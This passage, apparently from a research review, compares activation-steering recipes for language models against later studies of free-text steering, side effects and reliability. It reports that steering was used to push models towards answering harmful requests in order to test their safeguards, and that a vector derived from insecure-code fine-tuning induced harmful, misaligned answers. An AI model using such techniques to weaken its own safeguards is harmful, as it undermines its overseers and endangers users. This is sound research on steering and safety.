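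If Im and Li's classifier directions were that close to the mean difference, capping the multiplier at 3 could have limited their performance. At its shortest, the classifier vector is about half as long as the mean difference, so multiplying it by 3 has about the same effect as multiplying the mean difference by 1.5. The cap would be too low if the mean difference did best in validation with a multiplier of 2 or more, but Im and Li don't report which multipliers they selected. A fairer test would scale all four vectors to the same length, or widen the range of multipliers until every method's performance had started to fall.

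### Does the vector carry a behaviour or a letter?

In the multiple-choice tests, the model expresses every behaviour by choosing A or B, so a vector could score well by favouring a letter. Gao and colleagues tested for this with questions about social norms. They built CAA vectors from prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then changed what the letters meant without changing the vectors. The vector for "expected" should then favour whichever letter now has that meaning if it encodes the concept, but still favour C if it encodes the letter.

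Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the vectors mostly pushed the models towards an answer's letter rather than its meaning. With the original lettering, steering widened the gap in log-probability between the target answer and its opposite by 4.63. Under the five other letterings, the push towards the old letters was still between 3.00 and 4.13, while the push towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. A follow-up tested the part of the vector that lay in the few directions to which the letter probabilities are most sensitive. This part had only 15% of the vector's squared length but kept 96% of the letter effect.

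Results on other material were mixed. In a test of logical inference, letters had a stronger effect than meaning on average, though the reverse was true for one model, Qwen. Meaning had the stronger effect on average in a second dataset about social norms. Gao and colleagues had deliberately kept the letter assignments fixed when they built these vectors. When they averaged vectors over all six possible assignments, the letter effect shrank in every model.

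The problem is probably smaller for Im and Li. When Gao and colleagues swapped the answer labels A and B in tests of the published Llama 2 vectors for refusal and hallucination, the effect on the intended answer was 0.94 to 1.10 times as large as before. Im and Li's choice of layer also helps. In the newer models, the letter of an answer had a larger effect than its meaning only in layers past the halfway point, and Im and Li used layer 13 of 32.

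However, balancing the answer letters does not entirely remove their influence. Tan and colleagues randomised the letters, used the same model and layer, and still found corrigibility easier to steer when the correct answer was B and self-awareness easier to steer when it was A.

Balancing the answer letters can also work against PCA. Averaging cancels the contrast between A and B, but PCA of differences treats that contrast as variation because it flips from pair to pair. It may well be the largest variation in the data, since Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by letter. PCA would then return a direction that pushes the model towards one letter, which helps on half of the questions and hurts on the other half. This could explain why PCA had so little effect on average APC for refusal. However, a strong push towards one letter would have drawn accuracy towards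 50%, and accuracy stayed at 64% with either sign, so the vector was probably too short to do much in any direction.

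## Do later studies agree, and what follows for representation engineering?

Im and Li ranked their four recipes on one model, and the mean difference clearly beat the others only on multiple-choice questions. Other teams have tested the same or similar recipes on newer models that write free text. Most of their direct comparisons also favour the mean difference over PCA and classifier directions, but the teams found that a written prompt usually controls a model better than any of these vectors.

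### Free-text tests on Gemma 2

Wu, Arora and colleagues published the closest comparison, *AxBench*, in January 2025, shortly before Im and Li's paper, so it is independent evidence. They tried to make two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, include a given concept in their answers. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each model. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary answers to other instructions.

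The test included the original RepE procedure with randomly paired activations, which Zou and colleagues call linear artificial tomography (LAT). Im and Li's argument against PCA does not cover LAT.

Wu and colleagues scaled all these directions to length 1. They chose the steering strength separately for each method and concept, trying 14 settings on five instructions and testing the best one on five others. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, addressing the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

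They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA of positive activations | 0.105 | 0.652 |
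| Classifier direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Of the four vectors, the mean difference steered best at every layer tested. Its lead was large at layer 20 of the 9B model, where it scored 0.322 compared with 0.128 for the runner-up, but small at layer 31, where it scored 0.158 compared with 0.134 for LAT.

LAT's score suggests that the original RepE procedure also finds a worse direction than the mean difference, at least for concepts of this kind. One likely reason is that random pairing joins two examples of the same class about half the time, and those examples don't differ in whether they have the concept. Other differences between the texts then influence the principal component more.

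The classifier direction detected concepts about as well as the mean difference but steered worst of the four. This fits Kenneth Li and colleagues' suggestion that the direction most correlated with a property may not be the one that produces it. Because Wu and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each method, the result also makes vector length a less likely explanation for the classifier's poor results in Im and Li's multiple-choice tests. Length could still be a factor, since they multiplied each strength setting by the largest activation found along the direction, which could leave some methods with too narrow a range.

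A score of 0.239 out of 2 is still poor, and prompting scored almost four times as much. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543 by training a vector both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more probable. A vector trained only to make those answers more probable scored 0.026, so training on the output isn't enough by itself.

The data may have worsened the performance of the mean difference method. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive answers and Gemma the negative ones, so the difference between the averages of the two sets includes any difference in style between the two models. Matched pairs would have removed much of this difference in style.

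In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues used matched pairs when they compared 23 methods on the same two models. Each pair contains two answers to the same instruction that differ in whether they express the concept. No activation method made either model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects. These side effects include less fluent text, lower scores on general tasks, and changes in safety and truthfulness.

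Yang and colleagues also found that trained methods tended to balance effect and side effects better than untrained ones such as the mean difference, PCA and LAT. This doesn't reverse Im and Li's ranking, because the finding is about the trained methods as a group, which includes the classifier direction but also much more elaborate methods that vary the steering with the activation. It does suggest that training an intervention can work better than using the best untrained vector.

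### Adding a direction or removing it

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 17 datasets. They steered each model towards answering harmful requests, to test its safeguards, and towards less hallucination and less bias. After each intervention, they measured changes in behaviours they had not targeted.

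They report that "DIM" (difference in means) is consistently effective. But their DIM deletes the component of each activation that lies along the mean difference, at every layer, rather than adding the mean difference to the activations. A second method, ACE, combines this kind of deletion with a fixed shift at one layer. Their CAA, which adds the mean difference at one layer, is the method closest to Im and Li's.

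The table gives the effect on the target behaviour divided by the typical change in all the other behaviours, so a higher number means a better trade-off. A negative number means the target behaviour moved the wrong way.

| Target and model | CAA | PCA | LAT | DIM | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, Gemma | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 | – | 5.96 |
| Harmfulness, Llama | 0.87 | 0.53 | −0.28 | 6.50 | 7.72 |
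| Harmfulness, Qwen | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 4.48 | 9.40 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 | −0.66 | −0.96 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 0.77 | 1.71 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Bias, Gemma | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 | 5.22 | 2.00 |
| Bias, Llama | 4.14 | 2.12 | 1.40 | 5.46 | 4.08 |
| Bias, Qwen | −0.05 | 5.18 | 8.70 | 6.76 | 2.09 |

Among the three methods that add a vector, CAA has the best ratio in four of the nine cases, LAT in four and PCA in one. In two of CAA's four cases, its ratios are only 0.00 and 0.04, and it had almost no effect. These results are the clearest evidence against a general rule that the mean difference is the best vector to add.

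However, the comparison doesn't isolate the recipe. Siu and colleagues built the CAA vectors from multiple-choice prompts and the others from different formats. They added the CAA vector only after the user's instruction but the PCA and LAT vectors at every token, and they applied LAT at a series of layers. The multiple-choice format may handicap CAA on open-ended requests, given the problem with answer letters. LAT may have benefited from its extra layers, which Zou and colleagues had recommended.

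CAA and DIM both start from a mean difference, but on harmfulness DIM's ratio was about 7 times CAA's in Llama and 28 times in Qwen. Part of that gap may come from differences in prompt format and number of layers. Even so, a user who has found a good direction has to decide how to apply it, and Im and Li's theorem covers only addition.

Every method had side effects. Reasoning scores hardly changed, but social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, worsened by as much as 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama.

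### Can very different vectors have the same effect?

In February 2026, Venkatesh and Kurapath's *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argued that researchers cannot identify a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour, which seems to make the choice of steering method irrelevant. If some direction has no effect on later layers, a researcher can add any amount of it to a steering vector without changing the output. Many vectors would then have the same effect, so nobody could claim that one in particular is the model's representation of honesty, for example.

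To test this, they computed a mean difference and the first principal component of the activations for five traits in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They steered with each vector and had classifiers score the outputs. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Across all ten combinations of trait and model, the difference was at most about 0.25. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions can be equivalent.

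A cosine of −0.54 is an angle of about 123 degrees, so the two directions are closer to perpendicular than to opposite. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the angle could equally be 57 degrees.

The published comparison sets steered outputs only against each other and includes no score without steering, so two vectors that both did nothing would look equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but they give no figures for the PCA vector's effect and do not report matching the two vectors' lengths. If they used the usual unit-length component, it may have been too short to have much effect.

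Another of their tests did match lengths, and its results are hard to reconcile with equivalence. They added a perpendicular vector of the same length to the mean difference and measured how much the model's raw next-token scores changed. The extra vector changed the scores by 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had. If the two interventions were equivalent, the scores should have stayed almost the same.

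Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores more than adding a perpendicular vector did, but geometry alone predicts this. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the original, so the replacement moves the activation √2 times as far as the addition does. The expected ratio of the smaller change to the larger is therefore 1/√2, or 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73, while those for Llama are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68.

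The theoretical point still holds, because some directions may well have no effect on a model's output. But the experiment doesn't show that PCA and the mean difference steer equally well.

Research on a different problem provides a length-matched comparison of the two. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether steering can do the same. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, measured how this shifted the activations on 6,000 prompts, and used the average shift as a steering vector for the original model.

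They also ran PCA on the same shifts, after subtracting the average, and rescaled the result to the length of the mean difference. When they steered with the first principal component, none of the 313 answers was both harmful and coherent. When they steered with the mean difference, at the same layers and strength, 23% of answers were both in one experiment and 34% in another. A weighted combination of the first ten components reached 13%.

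Im and Li's argument predicts this failure when the differences all point in the same direction. The evidence has two weaknesses. The shifts are differences between two models rather than between two answers. The measure also excludes incoherent text, so a result of 0% could mean either that the vector had no effect or that it made the output incoherent.

### When the mean difference works

Even if the mean difference is usually the best of these vectors, it steers some behaviours well and others hardly at all. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, Braun (2025) used 36 multiple-choice datasets to investigate why. Like Im and Li, Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat and steered at layer 13.

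Two measurements on the training activations predicted success. One is the agreement among the pairwise differences, measured as the average cosine similarity between each difference dᵢ and the mean difference δ. The other is how well the positive and negative activations separate along δ:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two classes along δ, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Datasets with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. The share of such inputs ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

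Braun's measurements also show how much the optimal vector achieves under Im and Li's own objective. The mean difference removes ‖δ‖² from the unsteered loss, E‖d‖². Let M be the average length of the differences divided by the length of their mean:

M = E‖d‖ / ‖δ‖

The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so E‖d‖² is at least M²‖δ‖², and the mean difference removes at most 1/M² of the loss. M was about 2 in Braun's most steerable datasets and above 4 in the least steerable ones. The best possible fixed vector therefore removed at most about 25% of the squared error in the most steerable datasets and about 6% in the least steerable.

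These shares are small, yet steering clearly worked on the easy datasets. Much of the rest, such as the contrast between answer letters, may be irrelevant to the behaviour.

Braun compared seven types of training prompt. Adding instructions or worked examples made the pairwise differences agree more, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable. Agreement therefore helps to predict which behaviours will be easy to steer, but raising it in the training data isn't enough to make a behaviour steerable. Braun notes that the test questions used the format of the simplest training prompts, which may have favoured the vectors built from those prompts. The findings are also correlations from a single model.

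### What this means in practice

Im and Li recommend the mean difference, and later evidence mostly supports it as a default among simple fixed vectors. It needs no training and only one pass through the model for each example. But given the results from Gemma 2, a user should first check whether a prompt is enough. Steering is more attractive when the user needs to adjust the strength of a behaviour continuously, which a prompt does not directly allow.

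Other researchers already treat the mean difference as the standard choice, though not necessarily because of Im and Li. Wu and colleagues published mean-difference vectors for about 16,000 concepts after running their own tests. In two 2026 papers, Cao and colleagues used the mean difference for their main experiments, and Venkatesh and Kurapath used it as their reference vector. Both papers cite the original CAA paper but not Im and Li.

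Im and Li also advise paying attention to the data, because a vector can only be as good as the separation between the positive and negative examples. Based on Braun's work, users can check before steering whether the pairwise differences point in many directions or the two classes overlap along their mean difference. In either case, a fixed vector will probably be unreliable. The number of examples matters less after a certain point. For most of the 36 datasets, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and with 150 pairs the similarity was above 0.95.

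Their third recommendation is to steer selectively, because adding the vector to every input can harm answers that were already correct. They point to methods from 2024 that apply a vector only when some measurement passes a threshold, or that choose among several vectors. Another option is to compute the vector only from questions the model gets wrong. The theorem gives the best average shift for those errors, which may differ from the mean difference over all questions. The user would still need a way to recognise similar errors during use, or the vector would again harm correct answers.

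The mean difference might also work as the detector. It was among the best methods for detecting concepts in Wu and colleagues' tests, so a system could measure where an activation lies along the vector and add the vector only when the activation is on the negative side. This would work best for behaviours whose two classes separate cleanly, which Braun found are already the easiest to steer. It is also easier to detect that a text mentions a bridge than that a model is about to give a wrong answer.

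Conditional steering has had mixed results so far. Siu and colleagues combined it with DIM and cut Gemma's hallucinations by 54.5% on one set of prompts. But when they used conditional steering to reduce hallucination in Llama, the model became much more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests. A condition limits which inputs are steered, but steering can still change other behaviours on those inputs.

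Finally, Im and Li warn against equating a behaviour with a single direction. Braun's prompt experiments support this warning better than the comparison between PCA and the mean difference does, because Braun measured every vector against the unsteered model. Vectors computed for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they worked about equally well on average. Each was a mean difference, so it was optimal for its own training data under Im and Li's objective. A vector labelled "corrigibility" is therefore better understood as the average contrast in a particular set of examples, and changing the examples may produce a very different vector.
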